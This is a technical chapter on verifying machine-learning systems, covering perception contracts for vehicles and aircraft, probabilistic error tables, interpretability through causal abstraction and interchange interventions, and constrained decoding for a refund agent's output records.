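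Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, judge an error by its effect on the system. They start from an *invariant*, a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step, such as "the car is in its lane". A *perception contract* then specifies, for each true position, which estimates the car can act on without breaking the invariant.

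A simplified car shows how this works. Let x be its distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, which must stay between −1 and 1. The controller receives an estimate x̂ and moves the car left by half of it, so the next position is x − x̂/2. That position is inside the lane exactly when

2x − 2 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 2.

Errors in the estimate matter more near the edge of the lane, mainly in one direction. At the centre, the estimate may be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right edge, where x = 1, it must lie between 0 and 4, so it may be at most 1 metre too low. An estimate of −0.1 there would move the car to 1.05, which is outside the lane.

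Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the general definition. Let M(x) be the set of acceptable estimates when the true state is x. M is a perception contract for a requirement R, over a stated range of states and environments, if it meets two conditions:

- *Conformance*: whenever the true state is x, the perception component's estimate lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the system satisfies R even if the estimate can be any value in M(x) at every step.

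Engineers prove correctness with established methods for control systems, but they can only test conformance because, as Astorga and colleagues point out, no formal specification defines which images correspond to which position. Widening M makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder, because a very wide M allows errors that crash the car.

Astorga and colleagues find M by alternating between two programs. The first proposes a formula satisfied by every pair of true and estimated values from a set of labelled images. The second searches for a pair that satisfies the formula but breaks the invariant, and returns any it finds so that the first can try again. They applied this to a lane-following electric vehicle and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. They also recommend checking a test vehicle's estimates against the contract, rather than only watching whether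 it stays in its lane, because an estimate that is harmless on a dry road may still break the contract if it would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet road.

### Finding the conditions for a safe landing

Li and colleagues extended the method to aircraft that land using a camera. In their simulation, the aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of about 120 metres, and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a conventional algorithm uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and angle. The environment varies only in the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

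Their algorithm, DaRePC, looks for conditions in which it can prove a safe landing:

1. Sample states and environments, record the estimates, and fit a contract that contains the required share of them.
2. Calculate every state that the aircraft could reach if its estimates met the contract.
3. If all of those states are inside the boxes, stop and report the contract and its environments.
4. If at some moment all of them are outside, report a counterexample.
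5. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller sets, remove environments in which the estimates are poor, and start again.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can look circular, because they have to test conformance wherever the aircraft can go but need the contract to work out where that is. They begin with a generous range of states and then reason forward in time, as with the notes field. If the aircraft is inside the calculated set now and its estimate meets the contract, it will be inside the set at the next step. This reasoning is valid as long as the calculated set never leaves the range of states that they tested.

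After 12 rounds, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions for which the proof succeeded. Unsurprisingly, it had removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light. It had also removed a region with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun at certain low angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. Sun at the same angles helped in dimmer light. In 10 simulated landings under the excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes 8 times.

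The proof is weaker than it sounds because it requires the estimates to meet the contract at every step. Li and colleagues aimed for only 90% conformance, and they measured it on the same samples they had used to fit the contract, which biases the result upward. In a separate check of 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates met the contract. That still leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing, and the proof does not cover a landing once a violation occurs. All 30 landings were safe, which by itself supports a failure rate of at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. The contract was mainly useful here for exposing the glare.

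Results were similar for a drone that flies through gates, with an even looser target of 70%. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions were unsafe. For the landing system, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later replaced the invariant with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the goal that must keep shrinking. Their paper, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, includes images from Google Earth as well as rendered ones.

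A perception contract maps the true state to the possible estimates, but a running system has only the estimate. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore trained a network to perform the inverse mapping, from an estimate to a set that should contain the true value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a similar inversion to correct perception at run time.

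### Replacing a network with a table of probabilities

A perception contract specifies a set of allowed estimates but not how likely each one is. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used probabilities instead. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer.

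They sorted distances and headings into three classes each, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it confused one class with another. The resulting tables took the place of both the camera and the network. This is the table for heading:

| True class | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

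A program called PRISM then combined the tables with simple models of the aircraft and its controller. It calculated the probability that the aircraft would ever be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the probability that it would ever turn more than 35 degrees away from the line. The size of the tables depends only on the number of classes, so the method works equally well for a network with a thousand times as many weights.

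The percentages are estimates. The 0% in the second row is based on 2,101 images and is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used the counts behind each row to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities.

A more serious weakness is that the model draws each estimate independently of earlier ones. If low sun causes TaxiNet to make an error now, it will probably cause another a second later, and it takes several errors in a row to carry an aircraft off a taxiway. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building separate tables for bright and dark images, because a single pooled table treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one moment to the next. Perception contracts avoid the problem because their correctness condition covers every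 sequence of acceptable estimates, including the same error repeated.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), from the same research group, works in the opposite direction. It starts from the safety requirement, the controller and the aircraft, and derives the *weakest assumption* about perception, which is the loosest condition on the estimates that still keeps the system safe. For the simplified car, the weakest assumption is that the estimate lies in the interval from 2x − 2 to 2x + 2, since any estimate outside it puts the car out of its lane.

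Engineers can derive the assumption before training a network and then use it to judge each candidate. The researchers combined the assumption with a table of TaxiNet's errors. When the aircraft was in distance class 0, TaxiNet reported class 1 in 68.1% of cases. This error is dangerous only if the controller then steers the wrong way, which engineers can't tell from the error rate alone.

### Mixing proofs, tests and supplier guarantees

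*ScenicProver* combines several kinds of evidence in one calculation. Its main example is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. If both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's estimate is wrong.

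The researchers proved this step, and the rule that triggers the brakes, in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They assumed a probability of at least 99% that the brakes slow the car as specified. Both sensor guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers could run all their tests on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the combined argument showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of simulation gave a lower bound of 91.55%. For a drone flying beside a wall in wind, the bounds were 99.81% with the sensor guarantees and 99.61% without them, at 99.9% confidence.

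Fifteen minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees gave a better result than eight hours without them. But 94.59% is weak evidence about a braking system, because up to one situation in 18 could still go wrong. One percentage point of that shortfall comes from the assumption about the brakes, and further simulation would not remove it. The example also modeled the camera as the true distance plus a little random noise, so it demonstrates the method but does not test an actual vision network.

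### Proving a braking system safe inside an image model

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the vision network in the analysis and replaced only the camera, using a second network (the image model) to generate its images, as in the cGAN benchmark. The verifier can then calculate bounds through the whole loop, from the car's state to the image, the estimated distance, the braking command and the next state.

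Earlier researchers used image models that varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning, so nobody could tell which weather or lighting a proof covered. Akinwande and colleagues trained a model with a few inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. A range for each input defines the conditions, and the proof covers every image the model can generate within those ranges.

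The starting states, in which the car is up to 60 metres from an obstacle and travelling at up to 30 metres per second, were divided into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as *verified* if the car stops in time from every state in it, and as *falsified* if sampling finds a state in it that leads to a collision.

| Image model | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| older, greyscale | earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
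| older, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| new, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the falsified cells are not evidence of a fault in the networks. The modelled car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second under full braking, so a collision is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting states, whatever the controller.

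Within the image model, the guarantee for the verified cells is much stronger than *ScenicProver*'s because it has no failure rate. But the complete result uses the older, less realistic image model. Its greyscale images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's, where 1 means identical structure, while the new colour model's scored 0.823. The researchers also replaced the colour system's original vision network with a simpler one. In about 10 hours on one graphics processor, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. The original estimates distances more than twice as accurately, so choosing a network because it is easy to verify may make the car less accurate.

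### The unverified image model

These methods arguably only move the gap in the guarantee to the image model or simulator, which nobody can show matches what a real camera would see. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera, and they trained and tested it on simulated images. *ScenicProver* likewise claims soundness only for the simulated system.

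Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, share the worry that learned image models may leave out images the camera could take, so they calculate the images from geometry instead. For a robot arm with two links, they cut the picture into one piece per link, work out how each piece turns and moves as the joints turn, and derive upper and lower bounds for every pixel. The method gives true bounds for standard test problems such as balancing a pole. It requires knowing how every object in the scene looks and moves, which is realistic for a drawn pole but not for a wet street.

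Perception contracts are more practical because engineers can test conformance without an image model. They drive a car fitted with accurate position sensors, compare the network's estimates with the true positions, and count how many estimates fall outside M(x). The proof then depends only on a model of how the car moves, which engineers understand far better than the appearance of streets. However, the tests can only estimate a failure rate, with all the limits of sampling. If a car makes 20 estimates a second, even a rate of one violation per 10,000 estimates means a violation about every eight minutes.

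The critic is right that none of these results proves a real vehicle safe, but engineers can still use them. They can use a falsified cell to choose which speed and distance to try on a test track, and a perception contract to determine how accurate the estimates must be. The problem applies much less to the refund agent, because the shop has thousands of real emails to sample from. It doesn't need to simulate its customers unless it wants to know how they will behave once they have learned what the agent accepts.

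## Testing whether part of a network plays its specified role

Every contract in the refund agent so far covers something that crosses an interface, such as a record, a payment call or a score, but the policy check inside the planner has no interface. Testing the planner on pairs of records that differ only in the reason for a refund can show that it responds to the reason, but not whether some part of the network compares that reason with the policy.

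To look for that part, a reviewer needs the planner's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer. The shop buys access to its model and never sees these activations, so it would have to switch to a model with public weights or persuade the supplier to run the tests.

### Information that a network carries but does not use

One common method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a variable from the network's activations. Suppose the engineers run 2,000 records through the planner, save the activations of one layer, and label each record "covered by the policy" or "not covered". A probe trained on this data then predicts the labels of new records with 97% accuracy. The layer therefore contains enough information to determine whether a record is covered. But the layer has to carry most of the record forward anyway, and the probe may be working out the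 answer from that. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this a fundamental limit of probes, because nothing guarantees that the information a probe finds plays a causal role in the network's behaviour.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case by adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model writes exactly the same text as before, but a probe could still read the subject's gender from it perfectly.

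Some methods for finding variables in a network come with a proof that they recover a feature of its activations almost uniquely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even this does not establish that the network computes with the feature. Establishing that requires changing the feature and observing what happens to the output.

### Swapping internal states

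Suppose a design adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. Engineers have trained a network that adds three numbers correctly, and the reviewer suspects that a certain group of its neurons holds S.

To perform an interchange intervention, the reviewer runs the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 0), and saves the state of those neurons. In the design, S is 9 for this input. The reviewer then runs the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but overwrites the same neurons with the saved state and lets the network finish. If the neurons hold S, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

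The wrong answers are informative too, if the reviewer picks the numbers well. With the source (4, 5, 0), the network outputs 9 if the neurons hold only a, only b, or the entire input. The source (4, 6, 1) separates these cases:

| What the swapped neurons hold | Output for base (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| S | 13 |
| the entire input | 11 |
| only b | 10 |
| only a | 9 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

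An alignment map records the reviewer's claim about which part of the network's state stands for which variable of the design. Let D(b, s) be the design's output on base b when the variable takes its value from source s. Let N(b, s) be the network's output when the corresponding part of its state comes from s. The design is a *causal abstraction* of the network, under that map, if

D(b, s) = N(b, s) for every base b and every source s.

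Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, develop this idea into a general theory for mechanistic interpretability, the search for understandable algorithms inside trained networks. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair, so researchers report *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which it holds. If a, b and c each range from 0 to 99, there are a million inputs and a trillion pairs, so the reviewer can test only a sample. By the zero-failure rule, 2,995 independent swaps without a disagreement support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the disagreement rate.

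High accuracy can be misleading when most swaps should change nothing. Suppose the shop's policy covers 90% of refund requests. Two randomly chosen requests get the same verdict 82% of the time, and in those cases the design predicts that a swap will change nothing. A reviewer who swapped neurons that the planner ignores would therefore score about 82%. It is better to report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the verdict should change.

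### A correct network with the wrong structure

Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a very small example of a network that always produces the right output but does not have the designed structure. The design stores two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, in separate variables and outputs "true" only if both are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

- h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
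- "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1, otherwise "false".

The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs. According to the alignment map, h1 stands for p and h2 for q. The reviewer now takes h1 from a source and h2 from a base. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the design predicts "true" for four of them:

| h1 from (p, q) | h2 from (p, q) | Sum | Network | Design |
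|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.95 | false | true |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | false | true |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | false | true |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.05 | true | true |

The network agrees with the design on the other 12 pairs. Swapping h2 instead of h1 also produces three disagreements, so 6 of 32 swaps fail and the accuracy is 81.25%. This is barely better than the 75% a network would score by answering "false" after every swap.

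The swaps fail because h1 contains a little of q, and h2 a little of p, and the network needs both traces to get from 0.95 to above 1. This matters to anyone who plans to use h1 as a record of p, for example to monitor it at run time or to correct it by hand, as a doctor might correct a concept bottleneck. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right output, because no ordinary input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5.

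### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose that in the addition network one neuron holds S + c, another holds S − c, and the output is the first of them. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the values 6 and 0, and the source (4, 5, 0) gives 9 and 9. Copying the first neuron or both neurons from the source produces 9, but the correct output is 12. The average of the two neurons is S, and half their difference is c. If the reviewer takes S = 9 from the source and keeps c = 3 from the base, the neurons become 12 and 6, and the output is 12. Geometrically, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees and replaces one of the new coordinates with its value from the source.

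*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a variable of the design, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Pick a base and a source, and calculate the design's output after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both sets of activations, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
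5. Adjust the rotation so that the network becomes more likely to give the design's output. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many pairs, then measure the accuracy on new pairs.

When k = 1, the swap changes the base activations h_b to

h′ = h_b + ⟨v, h_s − h_b⟩ v,

where h_s is the source activations, v is the direction that DAS has found, and the angle brackets measure how far the source and the base differ along it.

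In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits a 2023 study with making the method practical for large language models. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights, is among the larger models on which researchers have tried it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained an alignment map for one of its layers on 34,400 pairs in 95 minutes on a single graphics processor. Searching all 32 layers would take about two days, which is feasible, but it is harder to determine whether a good score means what it appears to mean.

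### Any network can be matched to any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that without such a restriction, the definition can't rule out any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, because some alignment map will make every swap produce the output the algorithm predicts.

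The theorem has technical conditions, most of which ordinary networks plausibly meet. The most important is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can then do the work that the design assigns to the network, by recovering the input, calculating the variable, and choosing activations that lead the network to the required output.

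Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the answer. They tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched the two smallest trained models, though less accurately, and neither of these had learned the task.

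The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though the researchers admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it.

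### Several algorithms can fit one network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also cite a proof by Méloux and others (2025) that a network's causal abstraction need not be unique. For example, suppose a network keeps a, b and c in three neurons and adds all three at once. If the reviewer assigns S to the first two neurons, swapping both gives the source's a + b plus the base's c, as the design predicts.

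Another reviewer, whose design computes T = b + c first and then adds a, assigns T to the last two neurons and also gets a perfect score. Yet the network never computes S or T as a separate step. Allowing only rotations and a single dimension does not prevent this, because swapping along the diagonal between two neurons changes their sum by the right amount.

Both designs correctly predict the result of every swap, so a reviewer who only needs those predictions can use either. But the score can't support the claim that the network first adds a and b, or that a fault in its output must come from one of those two steps.

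### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the elaborate maps that fit a random network, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that spurious matches remain, which they call *parasite features*. Each depends on two directions in the network's activations. A *discriminative direction* separates the inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A *steering direction* changes the output, for example from "is" to "are". The alignment map can connect the two during the swap even if the network does not.

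With a general linear map, a swap along one dimension has the form

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where r is the direction in which the map reads the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it writes the result. In a rotation they are the same. A more general map can read gender and write verb number.

Suppose the activations contain two relevant numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and later layers don't use it. The second makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" has (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping the value from the woman sentence into the man sentence adds 2 to both of the man sentence's numbers. Its state becomes (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". The swap wrongly suggests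 that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

A rotation can have the same effect if the unused direction separates the inputs widely enough. If the first number were −3 or 3, a swap along the diagonal would move the man's state from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), which also produces a plural verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasites exist for linear maps under fairly mild conditions and for rotations under stricter ones.

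They then searched for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. In the nonsense task, the model had to produce a plural verb for a feminine subject. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the other one by about 17, while a plain rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible map, with a factor of about 12. Allowing only rotations therefore protects against parasites less than one would hope.

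Nobody would believe that gender determines verb number, so that parasite is harmless. The second example is more worrying because other researchers had seriously proposed the variable involved. In two-digit addition, a design might compute a "carry" variable, which is true when the last digits add up to more than 9. It is true for 27 + 64 = 91 and false for 18 + 11 = 29. Swapping the carry value from the second sum into the first should give 81.

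Rotations could not find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to. Sutter, Yao and colleagues doubted the result and tested it in two ways:

- They trained maps to use the same carry information to change the answer by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy, although a carry has no reason to change a sum by 7.
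- They erased the two dimensions that the original map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

The model can evidently add without those dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. The first test is harder to dismiss, because a method that finds a "carry" worth 7 as easily as one worth 10 has little power to detect the real one.

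### What the defenders reply

In 2022, Geiger, Wu and colleagues made the stronger claim that swaps show how a network achieves its behaviour, and that a perfect score makes the design a faithful interpretation of the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues now hold that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and the results above support this view.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues provide part of the defence themselves. Their theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the accuracy was low. A map that has captured how the model represents the order of names should work just as well when the names change.

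Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, place the problem in an older philosophical debate about when a physical system implements a computation. An early answer was that it does so if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Many philosophers came to see this as too permissive because of "triviality arguments", which hold that such mappings are very easy to find. On this view, the theorem about unrestricted maps is a reason to debate which maps to allow, not to give up causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose to settle that question by looking at generalisation and prediction.

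Makelov and others (2024) had already warned of "interpretability illusions", in which a swap reads from a direction that later layers ignore and writes to one that is normally inactive. Wu and others replied that this is not necessarily a fault, since a genuine representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that a parasite is spurious because the direction it reads from and the one it writes to are causally unrelated, and that neither direction has to be ignored or inactive.

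That answer depends on what "causally unrelated" means, which they concede is hard to define. English grammar makes it obvious that gender and verb number are unrelated. The case of the carry is much less obvious, since both directions have to do with addition, and the conclusion there depends on the two extra tests. They also point out that finding a parasite doesn't prove the variable is absent, because the model may store it in a non-linear form.

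### Turning the dispute into checks

Both sides, then, agree that a score means little unless the reviewer knows what the same method would score where the role is absent. For the planner's policy check, this leads to six checks:

| Check | Applied to the policy check | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the map in advance | choose the layer, the number of dimensions and "rotations only" before seeing any result | the score is high only after many attempts with other settings |
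| Hold out whole kinds of input | fit the map on mugs and lamps, then test it on furniture and new kinds of damage | the score falls sharply |
| Control network | fit the same kind of map to a copy of the planner with random weights | the copy scores nearly as well |
| Control variable | fit a map that makes odd order numbers lead to refusals | this works nearly as well |
| Removal | erase the dimensions that the map found | the planner still refuses the right requests |
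| New task | keep the map fixed and ask the planner to explain its decision to the customer | the swap changes the payment but not the explanation |

Testing on new kinds of input and comparing against control networks mainly expose maps that are too flexible. Control variables and removal are better at exposing parasites, which can pass a test on new inputs. Removal needs the most caution, because the network may compensate for the missing part, and erasing too much may damage something else.

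Testing the swap on a new task is the most demanding check. If the planner determines whether the policy covers a request, the swap should also change other behaviour that depends on that question. A shortcut that connects the reason for a refund to the payment call would not be expected to change the letter to the customer as well. But a planner could check the policy separately for each task, so failing this test does not prove that the payment decision lacks a policy check.

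The engineers should set the pass mark relative to the controls. An accuracy of 95% is good evidence if the random copy and the order numbers score near chance, but almost none if they score 93%. The engineers also have to repeat the work when the supplier changes the model, because training may put the variable somewhere else. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes to a network's representation leave a given abstraction intact, but its theorem applies only to exact abstractions, so it doesn't cover one that scores 95%.

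The checks do not measure how often a role fails in ordinary use, so the planner still needs its sampling test even if its role passes all of them. For the shop, a separate call for the policy check is still cheaper.

### Training the role into place

Engineers who train their own network can avoid the search by deciding beforehand where the variable should be. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call their method *interchange intervention training*. The engineers assign a variable of the design to particular neurons, and each training step performs a swap on those neurons. The training loss measures the difference between the network's output after the swap and the design's:

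loss = Σ Loss(D(b, s), N(b, s)), summed over pairs of base b and source s.

Training then adjusts the network to fit a fixed alignment map, whereas DAS learns the map and leaves the network unchanged. If the loss is zero over all pairs, the design is a causal abstraction of the network. Fixing the map also prevents the engineers from finding a parasite by chance while searching through thousands of directions.

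In the small example with p and q, all 32 swaps agreed with the design after a single training step, and the network still gave the right output on all four inputs. The step raised the weight of p in h1 from 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight of q in h2 from 0.5 to 0.5512, and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on three larger tasks. In one, each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network must name. The design contains a variable for each digit and a rule for choosing among them. In all three tasks, networks given interchange intervention training handled unfamiliar combinations better and matched the designs more closely than networks trained on the variables as extra outputs or on added artificial examples.

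The method requires a design that someone can run as a program, since every swap needs a correct answer. For the policy check, the engineers would have to write rules that turn a reason and a product into "covered" or "not covered". If they can write rules for every request, they could run them as ordinary code and would not need a learned policy check. The method makes more sense when the rules cover one step and the network has to learn the rest, as with the digits. Each training step also requires running the network on both a base and a source. The guarantee covers only pairs in the training set.

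Another approach makes the whole network easier to read without assigning roles to particular parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then cut the model down to a small set of neurons and follow the computation from one to the next. Forcing more weights to zero made the models easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and training was very expensive. A reviewer would still have to check whether the neurons do what the design specifies.

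### Proofs built from an explanation

Swaps test an explanation on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate small transformers are on all their inputs. The transformers were trained to find the largest number in a short list.

The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every list and count the correct answers. The result is exact, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Understanding how the network works can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it. A proof can then check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, check that the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs gets more attention, and calculate how much the remaining numbers could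 disturb the result. Because this proof must assume the worst case for those disturbances, the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true one.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Bound propagation uses only the network's layers and weights, without a theory of how the network solves its task.

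A parasite can give a false explanation a high score in a swap test, but in these proofs a false explanation can only make the guarantee weak or useless, not false, because the proof checks every step against the actual weights. The proofs are hard to scale to larger networks because each part of a network also does small things that the explanation leaves out, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found that these allowances accumulate even in transformers that only find the largest number in a list, and identified this as a key challenge.

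## Enforcing the interface while the system runs

The planner's contract tolerates two wrong payment calls in 1,000 records, so some wrong calls will occur even if the planner passes every test. Ordinary code around the planner can stop some of them before any money moves. For example, a few lines of code can reject every request for a payment above €200. The engineers then only have to show that those lines work, which a reviewer can check by reading them, instead of showing that the planner never makes such a request. This guarantee covers only payments above €200, and it holds only if every payment passes through the code.

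### Blocking tokens that would break the format

The reader writes its record one token at a time. A *token* is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. *Constrained decoding* changes only how the software picks. Before each choice, the software removes every token that would make a valid record impossible.

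The software starts from the schema in the reader's contract and translates it into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the permitted texts:

```
record = '{"order":"' (eight digits) '","amount":' amount
         ',"reason":"' reason '"}'
amount = 1-9, then up to four digits
       | 1-4, then exactly five digits
       | 500000
reason = item_broken | item_missing | wrong_item | other
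```

The grammar has no arithmetic, so the upper limit of 500,000 cents becomes three patterns of digits. At each position, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete record:

| The text so far ends with | Allowed next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| `"order":"1048221` | one more digit, with or without the closing quotation mark | `16` |
| `"amount":` | digits that begin a permitted amount | `0`, `€`, `forty` |
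| `"amount":4000` | up to two more digits, or the comma that ends the amount | `000`, `.` |
| `"reason":"item_` | the beginning of `broken` or `missing` | `lost` |

The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero, scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks from the remaining tokens. It repeats this at each position.

Vocabularies can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and testing each one at every position would be slow. For a simple format like this one, the software can prepare the lists of allowed tokens in advance. Formats that allow lists inside lists have no limit on the number of situations to prepare for, so the software has to do some of the work during generation. Where only one continuation is possible, such as `,"reason":"`, the software can save time by inserting the text itself.

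The guarantee covers only finished records. If the reader reaches its length limit halfway through a record, it produces a fragment. Decoding software may also ignore a part of the schema it does not support, such as the upper limit on the amount, so the shop should still run every finished record through an ordinary schema check.

Blocking tokens can make the answers worse. Suppose a customer asks for "some money back" on an €80 order. At the amount, the reader would write "unclear" with a probability of 90%, 8000 with 6% and 4000 with 4%. The grammar above does not allow "unclear", so scaling raises the other two to 60% and 40%. The reader then records a definite amount that the customer never mentioned, and the record does not show that "unclear" was far more likely. The contract allows "unclear", so the engineers have to add it to the grammar as an alternative to the whole record.

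A strict format may also leave a model no room to work out an answer before writing it, but a format that lists the options can prevent mistakes. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, offered six models the same actions in two forms, as tools with fixed input schemas and as text commands. They did not study token blocking, but their results show that the form can greatly affect performance and that either form can do better. On household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with the schemas and 56.7 with the commands. On a shopping site, it scored 64.4 and 59.5, respectively.

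Shi, Pang and Li also had a model choose an action before writing it in the required form. If the form was wrong, the model had to correct it without changing the choice. This raised scores in all six settings they tried, by up to 9 points. The shop could similarly let the reader work out the answer in free text, then use a second, constrained call to write the record. Since the effect of the format varied so much between tasks, the engineers would need to compare both versions on the shop's own emails.

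### A valid record with the wrong amount

For the customer who wants half of €80 back, the reader might produce this record:

```
{"order":"10482216","amount":8000,"reason":"item_broken"}
```

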